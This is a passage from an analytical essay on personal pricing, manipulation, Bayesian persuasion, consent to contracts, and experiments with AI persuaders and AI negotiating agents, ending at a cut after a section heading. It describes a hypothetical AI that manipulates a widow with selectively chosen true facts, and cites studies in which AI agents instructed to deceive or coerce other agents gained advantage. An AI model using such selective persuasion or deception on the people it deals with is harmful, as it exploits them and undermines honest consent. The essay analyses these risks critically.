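If Instacart's account is right, this wasn't personal pricing. But sellers use random tests to find out what their customers will pay, so the tests could be a step towards personal pricing. The price differences are also far smaller than in the example above, where the first buyer pays more than three times as much as the third. Neither the test nor the FTC's summaries show that sellers are close to perfect discrimination.

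New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, addresses the buyer's ignorance. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set her price must generally display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" beside it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. A retailers' association sued, arguing that the notice violated its members' freedom of speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case.

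The law doesn't prohibit personal prices, and the notice doesn't tell the customer whether hers is higher or lower than other people's. The notice may still prompt her to check another shop or log out and look again. A customer with only one possible supplier can't do much with the warning, except perhaps refuse to buy. She loses little by refusing if the seller has already set the price close to the most she would pay and she can manage without the good.

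## Persuasion and manipulation in bargaining

A seller that knows a buyer's reservation price can charge her that price, and a persuasive seller can also raise it. If a buyer would pay at most 70 for a good, a seller that convinces her it is worth 100 can charge her 30 more. She may have learned something true about the good, or the seller may have manipulated her.

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A test of voluntariness based only on options can therefore miss it. A buyer with plenty of acceptable alternatives buys voluntarily in Olsaretti's sense even if the seller has played on her fears. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018),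 most medical ethicists think that manipulation invalidates a patient's consent, though they disagree about which kinds of influence count as manipulation.

### A persuader that tells only the truth

Suppose an AI system is trying to buy Ruth's house. It never tells her anything false, but it has enough information about her to predict her reaction to every sentence. It could tell her a thousand true things about selling, and it picks the five most likely to persuade her. One is that someone burgled a house on her street last year. It doesn't mention that this was the only burglary there in a decade.

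On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason, as people imagine hypnosis and subliminal advertising do. By that standard the AI isn't manipulating Ruth, because she hears the facts and thinks about them, but guilt trips wouldn't be manipulation either. A looser version counts any non-rational influence. This could include the AI's choice of words, since some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a "90% survival rate" than one described as having a "10% fatality rate". But it would also include dressing smartly for a job interview, which seems harmless.

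Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They are especially worried about hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Ruth's case fits this definition well. The AI mentioned the burglary because she has slept badly since her husband died. She knows the AI wants her house, but she can't easily find out why it brought up the burglary. The definition doesn't easily cover nagging and guilt trips, which are usually obvious to the person on the receiving end. The AI would also no longer count as manipulating Ruth if it explained its method to her, even if the burglary still frightened her into selling.

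Robert Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. True statements can produce all of these faults. Ruth may conclude that burglaries are common, feel more afraid than she has reason to be, and think too little about the price. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential but argues that it fails.

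Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classifies Noggle's account as one that depends on what the influencer intends. That makes it hard to apply to an AI that picks the sentence with the highest predicted chance of a sale, because the AI may have no view about whether Ruth's fear is excessive. Michael Klenk's account fits this case better, because on his view a manipulator disregards whether the method used shows the other person any reasons to do what the manipulator wants.

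Other philosophers count pressure short of coercion as manipulation. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but agrees to take it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. Just telling Ruth about a burglary doesn't pressure her in this way, because it doesn't make refusing any worse for her. The buyer would pressure her if it told her, truthfully, that it would phone every evening until she decided. In 2025 Noggle proposed that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. Someone who gives in to pressure mistakenly acts against their own better judgement, as Ruth would if she sold just to stop the calls.

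So the AI can manipulate Ruth even if it says only true things. On most of these accounts, how it chose its five facts matters more than whether they are true. If it told Ruth that her roof needs replacing and that she can't afford the work, it would be giving her good reasons to sell, even though it would profit from the sale. A rough test is whether she would still sell after considering the other 995 facts. Plenty of ordinary sales talk would fail this test, but customers know that salespeople are selective and can allow for it.

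### A sale to a rational buyer

Even a customer who allows for this perfectly can buy a lot of bad products. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full result to a judge. The same numbers apply to a sale.

Suppose 30 of every 100 products are good. A good one is worth 100 to the buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is fixed at 50. She therefore buys if she thinks the probability that the product is good is at least 0.5, assuming that she buys when indifferent. Without more information her estimate is 0.3, so she never buys.

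The seller can commit in advance to a test and to reporting the result. With a perfect test, the seller would sell only the 30 good products. The seller can sell more with a test that every good product passes and that each bad product passes with probability 3/7. On average, 30 of the 70 bad products then pass, so 60 products pass and half of them are good. A buyer who sees a pass raises her estimate of the probability that the product is good to exactly 0.5 and buys it.

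| Test | Products sold | Bad products sold | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Seller's best | 60 | 30 | 0 |

The buyer knows how the test works and why the seller chose it, and nobody lies to her. She still buys 60% of the time, although only 30% of the products are good.

No test can sell more than this. A rational buyer's estimates must average 0.3 over all the products, because she knows that 30% are good. If a fraction *q* of the products sell, her average estimate is at least 0.5*q*, so

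0.5*q* ≤ 0.3,

and *q* is at most 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the seller can't gain more from any other form of communication with a rational buyer. If an AI seller managed to sell 80 of these products at 50 each, at least some of its customers would have to be making mistakes.

The buyer's belief is correct, she can see how the seller is influencing her, and she can refuse without losing anything, so few of the accounts above would call this manipulation. But the seller decided what she could find out, and it used that power to keep the whole benefit of the information for itself. Informed consent usually means that a person understands the relevant facts she has been given, and a buyer can meet that standard even if the seller chose those facts to bring her just to the point of agreeing.

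### What the model leaves out

The price in the example is fixed. If the seller could set it, and each product cost 10 to supply, the seller would prefer a perfect test and a price just under 100. It would then sell 30 products for a profit of nearly 2,700, compared with 2,400 from selling 60 at a price of 50. Nobody would buy a bad product, but the buyers would still gain almost nothing.

The model also assumes that the seller must report the result honestly. If the seller could report anything, a buyer would have no reason to believe the report. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes that without this assumption, the judge in the courtroom version ignores the prosecutor and always acquits.

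But the seller can manage with much less commitment than this. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a seller who runs tests in private and shows only the results it likes, though it can't fake them. They prove that a seller who only wants to make a sale can still do as well as under full commitment if it can always run at least one test. The test just has to be harder to pass. Suppose everyone knows that the seller runs it twice and shows the better result. If a bad product passes each time with probability *x*, it passes at least once with probability

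1 − (1 − *x*)² = 3/7,

which gives an *x* of about 0.24. The buyer allows for the hidden result, and the seller still sells 60.

The seller in their model chooses the tests without knowing the quality. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) finds that outcomes that rely on chance, like this one, generally no longer hold if the seller already knows the quality and chooses only what evidence to show. The test is supposed to fail 40 of the bad products, but a seller who knew which ones they were would rather withhold those failures.

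The seller must also know exactly how sure the buyer needs to be. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) calls perfect knowledge of the other side's preferences one of the model's fundamental assumptions. If the buyer actually needs an estimate of 0.6, the test above produces no sales. A seller who knew this would let only 20 bad products pass, and a buyer who paid 50 for each product would gain 500 per 100 products tested. A cautious buyer therefore gets a better test, provided the seller believes she is cautious. A seller that knows her better can leave her a smaller margin for error.

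Finally, real people don't update their beliefs this well. They get tired or frightened, and they forget that the persuader chose which facts to show them. Measuring how much a skilled persuader can gain from this requires experiments.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people and AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting by text with a persuader. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

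| Human persuaders | Number | Average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims than before but weren't significantly more persuasive. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

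The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The total number of these claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. When more of the claims were inaccurate, participants were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

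Earlier experiments support this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 AI models on 76,977 people in the UK. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence increased its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but made some models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right under this instruction and 78% under others. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making more claims, since telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive.

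Personalisation added less than half a point on average. This is somewhat reassuring about an AI like the one trying to get Ruth's house, but the models had much less information about their listeners than that AI has about her. They had each participant's initial opinion and reasons for it and, in some versions, nine further details such as age and party.

In the fourth experiment, from 2026, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

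The effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

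### From opinions to contracts

People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey, and very little by giving away part of an unexpected pound. Someone selling a house has much more reason to check what she hears and get a second opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on what people thought and on what they did could be unrelated, and in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. We therefore can't infer from a 13-point shift on an opinion scale how much more someone would pay for a product. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite work by Salvi and others showing that conversations with AI can lead people to make purchases, which is closer to a bargain.

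The setting was also unusual. Participants were paid, and the conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. It is unclear how many people would talk to an AI salesperson for that long. The persuaders were strangers using text, and no group consisted of professional salespeople or negotiators, who might bargain better than debaters.

In one respect, though, persuading a buyer is easier than persuading a voter, because the buyer only has to stay convinced until she signs, not until the next election. If the effect has almost gone ten months later, she may regret the contract but is still bound by it. A seller with a million customers could also profit from a small average effect. The evidence probably applies best to cheap purchases that people make during a conversation, such as a subscription, and least well to large deals that take weeks and involve advisers.

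### Whether superhuman persuasion would void consent

We normally treat a person's agreement to a contract as some evidence that they expect to benefit from it. But if an AI could get Ruth to agree to sell her house, and could just as easily have got her to agree never to sell it, her agreement would be very weak evidence of what is good for her. It would also be hard to see why the agreement should bind her.

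Present systems are a long way from this. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. That is impressive, but about half of those who talked to the AI still didn't support the policy.

Persuasive ability doesn't void consent by itself. An excellent doctor might be able to talk a patient into almost anything, but her consent to an operation is still valid if the doctor uses this ability only to explain why the patient needs it. The patient can't easily tell whether the doctor is doing this, and if she can't check, the validity of her consent depends on intentions she has to take on trust.

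People can protect themselves by refusing to talk, provided that there are other buyers and sellers and they know they are talking to a salesperson. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) proposes that simulated salespeople should look different from human staff and announce when they are promoting something and for whom. This would help people decide whether to start a conversation. It might not protect those who continue, since Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. People who refuse to talk may also have to go without something they need if the AI controls it, and those who always refuse will miss good deals.

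People can also delay their decision, which should help because there is evidence that persuasion fades. But more than a third of the effect on opinions remained after a month, so a cooling-off period of a week or two might not be enough. The experiments also included no further contact with the persuaders, whereas a seller could call back every day. It could also say, perhaps truthfully, that the offer ends tonight. A legal right to cancel would help more than advice to wait, because the seller couldn't remove it by setting a deadline.

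The most promising reply is that people could use their own AI advisers. A perfect adviser would solve the problem of the 100 products, because the buyer would buy only the 30 good ones. An imperfect adviser may be much less useful than it sounds. Suppose the buyer's adviser recognises half of the bad products and never rejects a good one. If the seller keeps the same test, the adviser catches 15 of the 30 bad products that pass. The buyer then buys 45 products and gains 750.

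But a seller that knows about the adviser can make the test easier, letting 60 of the 70 bad products pass instead of 30. The adviser rejects half of these, leaving the buyer with 30 good products and 30 bad ones, the same as without advice. The seller can cancel out the advice in this way unless the adviser catches more than four sevenths of the bad products. If the adviser catches 80%, for example, at most 14 bad products get through, and the buyer gains at least 800.

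Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, a person who relies on others for information can be worse off with an extra informed party, because each party may reveal less when it expects others to reveal more.

An adviser therefore has to be nearly as good as the seller, or the seller has to be unaware of the adviser. The adviser must also resist persuasion by the seller's AI and be on the buyer's side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has access to the best systems, the companies that build them can decide which positions the systems will argue for. If the same company supplies both the seller's AI and the adviser, it can decide how hard the adviser looks for bad products.

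## Consent to terms one cannot understand

An adviser can help a buyer judge a product, but the buyer usually has to accept a contract as well. Companies generally handle this through notice and consent, in which the company discloses its terms and the buyer's agreement makes them binding.

American policy on internet privacy is a well-known example. In the late 1990s the FTC preferred to let websites regulate themselves (McDonald and Cranor 2008, *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*). A site didn't have to publish a privacy policy, but if it did, the FTC could take action against it for violating that policy. The hope was that people would compare policies and choose sites with better ones. Policies were also supposed to narrow a gap in knowledge. Only the company knows what it does with people's data, much as only the seller knows a car's quality in Akerlof's used-car market.

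This works only if customers read the terms, understand them, see how they combine, and can refuse.

### Terms that nobody reads

McDonald and Cranor estimated how long it would take an American to read the privacy policy of every website she visited, once a year. The median policy among 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, which takes about 10 minutes at 250 words a minute. From traffic data they estimated that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading every policy would take

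1,462 × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours,

or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. (Their conclusion gives 201 hours, which doesn't match their own inputs.) The number of sites is the shakiest part, because they had only weekly and monthly counts and had to scale them up.

"The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies" estimates that if Americans read the privacy policies of the websites they visit, the time lost would be worth $781 billion a year. Most of this comes from valuing an hour at work at $35.86, compared with $4.48 for an hour of leisure. If all the time is valued as leisure, the total falls to about $240 billion. That is still more than ten times the $21 billion that American online advertising was worth in 2007, so skipping the policies looks fairly sensible.

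In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About 74% accepted the privacy policy without opening it. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and let NameDrop share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Ninety-three percent agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

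Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney and pay for the surgery, and 83% accepted. Only four people mentioned the kidney when asked whether anything in the policies concerned them. Others may have noticed it without mentioning it, since the question was open-ended and some may have taken the clause for a joke. Participants also had little reason to be careful, because they were being paid for a survey and had been told that they could delete the account afterwards. But real customers may read even less. In a study of software companies' websites cited in the paper, fewer than 0.2% of more than 48,000 visitors opened the terms.

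### Clauses that combine

People who do read the terms may not understand them. McDonald and Cranor gave each volunteer one of six privacy policies and asked five multiple-choice questions about it, such as whether the company could put the volunteer on a marketing list. The median time to answer was 18 to 26 minutes, depending on the policy.

Someone can also understand every clause in a contract and still miss what the clauses do together. Suppose a farmer subscribes to an AI planning system. One clause lets the supplier change the price at a month's notice, another lets it keep her soil records in a format that only its software can open, and a third lets it delete the records if she cancels. She might reasonably accept any one of these, but together they expose her to holdup, because after a few seasons she can't leave without losing her records. A contract with 50 clauses has 1,225 pairs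 of clauses and 19,600 groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations will be harmless, but she has to identify the ones that aren't.

Companies can combine personal data in ways that no contract describes. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) gives the example of the American retailer Target. Its analysts looked at what women on its baby-shower registry bought, then searched for the same pattern in other customers' purchases to find out who else was probably pregnant. A woman who never joined the registry had told Target nothing about a pregnancy, but the company could infer it from the data of women who had joined. Refusing consent can't protect her if enough people like her give it.

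Finally, a customer may understand all the terms but agree because refusing is impractical. McDonald and Cranor point out that a book buyer can compare several shops, but Wikipedia has no direct substitute. Obar (2016) told Canada's privacy commissioner that NameDrop's would-be users wanted to join quickly, and one explained that this was how friends kept up with each other's lives. Better information doesn't help here, because the problem is a lack of alternatives. How serious it is depends on what the customer would have to give up. On Olsaretti's account, people usually join a social network voluntarily, since life without it is acceptable. The same may not be true of a farmer whose only buyer insists on the planning system.

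### The case against disclosure

The obvious remedy is a shorter notice, and people pay more attention to short texts shown to them directly. In another experiment that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, people shown a 451-word policy spent nearly a minute on it, while almost 80% of those given only a link agreed without clicking it.

Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that a privacy notice can't be both simple and faithful, a problem they call the transparency paradox. What happens to someone's data depends on details that would confuse even sophisticated users, so a notice short enough to follow has to leave out details that matter. A longer notice wouldn't be complete either, because companies find new uses for data after they collect it.

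Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) go further and reject mandatory disclosure as a general method of protecting people. They blame its failure on the politics that make lawmakers favour it, the incentives of the companies that write the disclosures, and above all people's limited ability to use them. Even if people could manage each disclosure by itself, they couldn't keep up with all of them. In *TMI?*, a review of their later book, Bubb retells their story of someone who reads every disclosure she meets in a day. Getting through breakfast is laborious, and she has to pause a television advert to read the fine print.

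They also argue that disclosure often harms the people it is supposed to help. For example, lawmakers might require a notice and then feel no need to do anything else. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they say policymakers should decide which problems need real regulation and what kind would help.

One reply, *Disclosure as Distribution*, questions whether "failure" is the right word, since disclosure can help people who never read it. The FTC could hold companies to policies that hardly any customers had opened, and a single journalist who found a kidney clause could embarrass the company. But this protection works only if someone who reads a harmful term can recognise it as harmful.

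### Long terms and unpredictable ones

NameDrop's terms were long but not hard to understand. Anyone who reached the kidney clause would have understood it, and a lawyer could have read the terms in half an hour and warned everyone else.

Other terms are short and clear, but nobody can tell what they will lead to. Suppose a farmer leases land from an AI system under the clause "each year's rent will be whatever the owner's model recommends". She understands every word, but neither she nor her lawyer can work out what she will pay, however long they study the lease, because the rent depends on calculations that no human can follow.

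She could still protect herself by limiting the rent. If the farm reliably earns her 60 a year before rent and she needs 20 to live on, a maximum rent of 30 leaves her at least 30. She can then agree to the lease without understanding the model, because she knows the most she could owe. But a limit like this covers only harms that someone has thought of and can measure. If the model also chose her crops, its choices could exhaust her soil even while the rent stayed below 30.

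### Why patients can consent

Patients regularly agree to operations they don't fully understand, and we don't usually consider their consent worthless. Barocas and Nissenbaum explain that a patient has other protections besides her signature. There are limits to what a doctor may ask of her, and an unusual or especially risky treatment can't be offered until experts and review boards have agreed that its likely benefits justify the risks. In online privacy, by contrast, almost anything is allowed once the user clicks to agree.

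A patient can leave technical questions to people who understand them and decide the ones she is best placed to answer. A singer can refuse an operation that might damage her voice without knowing how the surgeon would perform it. The surgeon also has a professional duty to act in her interest, while the other party to a bargain normally has no such duty.

This arrangement would be difficult to copy for contracts with a much more intelligent party. Medical review works because other doctors can evaluate the treatment. If no human can predict what a contract will do, a board of human experts would have the same difficulty as the person signing it. The board could still forbid certain outcomes, such as leaving someone without food or housing, but it would need help from other AI systems to judge whether a particular contract risked those outcomes.

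### An AI that reads the contract

Obar suggested that people get help with privacy policies, as they do with their taxes. AI could make this help much cheaper. *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (Arbel and Becher, 2022) examines tools that can simplify a contract, explain what it means for a particular customer and compare it with other companies' terms. In a later test, reported in *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, Arbel and Becher found that AI summaries were 67% shorter than the original contracts and saved nearly 15 minutes of reading. The summaries kept most of the essential information, though Arbel (2024) notes that the tools sometimes misread legal terms or left things out.

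If summaries cut McDonald and Cranor's 244 hours by the same proportion, reading them would still take about 81 hours a year. A summary is also a short notice, so it is just as hard to make both simple and faithful. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) presents one such tool and acknowledges that the tool's explanations may oversimplify. One advantage of an AI over a printed notice is that the customer can ask it questions. In *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) gave 22 people a summary and a chatbot for discussing it. The tool made them more aware of privacy, but they had difficulty trusting it.

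To save people the remaining 81 hours, the AI would have to make decisions too. Early web agents did this badly. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested how three now-old models handled banners asking permission to use cookies, the small files websites use to track visitors. When a banner blocked the page, the agents accepted it in 28 of 30 trials, and none opened the detailed settings. Two of the models also accepted every time the banner was a strip at the bottom of the page, which they could have ignored. But all three refused a crudely manipulative banner claiming that 97.3% of users chose "full activation". Newer models probably read better, but that wouldn't be enough if they still treated consent as an obstacle to finishing the task, as NameDrop's users did.

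*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an agent that makes routine choices based on the user's preferences, refers unclear or risky ones to her, and lets her review its reasons. If it referred 5% of 1,462 sites, she would have about 73 decisions a year, or one or two a week, which seems manageable. But the agent has to recognise which terms are risky, and a company that knew how it judged them could write harmful terms that looked routine. Arbel and Becher warn that sophisticated parties can exploit these tools, and that judges and policymakers may relax too soon, assuming customers now know what they are signing.

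### When the AI's agreement counts as the user's

People already sign contracts they may not fully understand because their lawyer has read the terms and advised them to sign. They do understand their arrangement with the lawyer. Similarly, a user could consent to whatever terms her AI accepts for her, provided she knows what it is allowed to agree to and how much it can commit her to.

*Anumati* (2026) points out that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, a person's electronic agent can bind her to a contract without her knowledge. If the other party then changes its terms and the agent carries on under the old ones, her legal risk can grow without her noticing.

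The AI must also work for her and not for the company that built it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) recommends as a model the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Under this model, an AI that used her access to a website to collect training data for its maker would exceed its authority and wrong her.

She must also be able to change her mind. This is difficult because her AI may pass parts of a task to other agents, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if she withdraws consent halfway through, the withdrawal may not reach all of them. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announces the European Law Institute's 25 non-binding model articles for AI that makes consumer contracts. The institute hopes legislators will adopt rules on how companies design and supply these assistants.

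Finally, like the buyer's adviser, the AI must be nearly as capable as the other side. The user can't judge whether it is, and she has to accept the AI's terms before it can read anyone else's. She could ask a second AI to check the first, but then she would have to trust the second.

Even so, trusting one adviser is easier than trusting 1,462 websites, because she can choose it carefully and others can test it. Testers could plant one clause like NameDrop's in each of 300 sample contracts. An adviser that missed 1% of such clauses would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score would be good evidence that it misses fewer than 1%.

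But the test covers only clauses like the planted ones, and human testers can't plant a trap that no human understands. They could have another AI design the traps, but they would then have to trust that AI to make them hard enough. The user still needs something like the farmer's maximum rent, which protects her against such terms even if her adviser misses the trap.

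## Experiments with AI negotiators

Someone whose AI agent is slightly worse than the other side's will probably get slightly worse terms, and researchers have begun to measure how much worse. AI systems are convenient for this because two of them can repeat the same negotiation many times while a researcher changes what one knows or how capable it is.

### A supplier that knows the buyer is in a hurry

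Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had an AI supplier bargain with an AI purchaser. Only the supplier was told the production cost, and only the purchaser was told the most it could pay. They exchanged prices for up to ten rounds, starting with the supplier, and reached a deal if they named the same price. In one version the cost was 40 and the purchaser's maximum was 120, and in the other they were 70 and 150. The surplus was 80 in both, so an even split would set the price at 80 in the first version and 110 in the second.

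The supplier had one of four levels of information about the purchaser:

- nothing
- a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry
- confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier
- all of this, and the purchaser's maximum price.

The supplier did best when it knew the maximum, getting 56% of the surplus in the first version (a price of about 85) and 68% in the second (about 124). But in the second version, a supplier that knew only that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other suppliers made almost no deals, although any price between 70 and 150 would have left both sides better off. Perhaps it knew that it could demand a high price, but not how high. The vague hint lowered the supplier's share slightly in one version and raised it in the other.

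Each condition had only three runs, so some of the results could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues also note that their data don't establish which set of agreement records belongs to which condition, which makes the collapse hard to check. They calculated the supplier's share only for deals below the purchaser's maximum, which excludes any deal in which the supplier took everything. They recorded prices and agreements, but not whether the purchaser realised what the supplier knew.

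Even so, the supplier's 68% share is far below the 100% it would get under perfect price discrimination. The supplier knew the purchaser's maximum but couldn't make a final offer until the last round, and the purchaser could keep countering with a lower price.

Private information doesn't always cause a market to fail. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between language models in which the buyer had private information about demand. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, though they took about three rounds, compared with an average of 1.25 for ideal bargainers. These agents, however, knew how likely each level of demand was, so the seller could estimate demand. Such results matter in practice because Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

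### What a more capable model gains

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 real products from a set of electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides saw the retail price, but only the seller saw an estimate of the wholesale cost. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, with five different buyer budgets for each product. This produced 20,250 negotiations (81 pairings × 50 products × 5 budgets).

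To estimate the financial cost of being the weaker negotiator, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, as the strong negotiator. They compared it with OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 model and two small Qwen models, one with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
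|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

The last column understates what a weak seller loses, because it measures revenue, not profit. If a product costs 80 and a strong seller gets 100 for it, selling for 14% less cuts the profit from 20 to 6. The table also covers only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. Over the whole tournament, including failed negotiations, GPT-4.1 made about 13 times as much profit as GPT-3.5.

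OpenAI's o3 won the largest discounts as a buyer and was very good at holding its price as a seller, but it completed fewer deals than average, so its good prices didn't necessarily make it more money.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents in trades of people's own belongings. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded on their behalf, with $100 each to spend, without asking them to approve any deals. Anthropic ran four parallel copies of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5. The four markets produced 782 deals in total. The employees then carried out the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, exchanging goods in 186 deals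 worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost its user 12 or 13%, whether buying or selling. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same person for $65. Anthropic cautions that these estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding promising deals to pursue.

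Weak sellers lost a similar fraction of the price in both experiments, but weak buyers lost much more in Anthropic's. This may be because Zhu and colleagues' buyers could see a retail price. Even a strong buyer got only 6% off that price, so a buyer that didn't haggle would lose no more than that. The broken bike in Anthropic's experiment had no known retail price. If this explanation is right, a public market price protects people with weak agents, and they are most exposed when they buy something with no obvious comparison, like the farmer's soil treatment.

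### Instructions and tone

People who can't get a better model might try giving theirs better instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for an AI negotiator. The agents all used GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with each other about 120,000 times, over a chair, a lease or a job.

Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on different issues, they also earned more points overall. But they got less from each deal than colder agents did. Agents with more dominant instructions got more from each deal but created less total value for the two sides. The warm agents' worse terms may be partly due to their closing deals that colder agents would have lost, since those may have been the deals with the least to gain.

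The best tone may also depend on who has power. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) cites research by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which expressing anger won concessions only when the other side had poor alternatives. An aggressive agent would then gain most from the people least able to walk away.

The overall winner of the competition had instructions to work out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before bargaining, and to keep this analysis hidden. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and took more value than 93% of its competitors.

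In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more, and after accounting for that, the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. This doesn't contradict the competition, because the competitors had days to test and rewrite their instructions, whereas the employees only mentioned a preferred style in an interview of less than ten minutes. A vague request to be tough probably adds little to what a capable model does anyway.

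Permission to cheat can make more difference. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to persuade, deceive or coerce other AI agents. When the other agent was reviewing a proposal, instructions to deceive raised the approval rate by about 31 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 6 for coercion. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the influencing agents could try again after a rejection and the agents in the comparison group couldn't. When two agents negotiated a meeting time, deception improved the deceiver's result by almost 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Persuasion and coercion helped much less, because many of those negotiations broke down.

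### Whether the losing side notices

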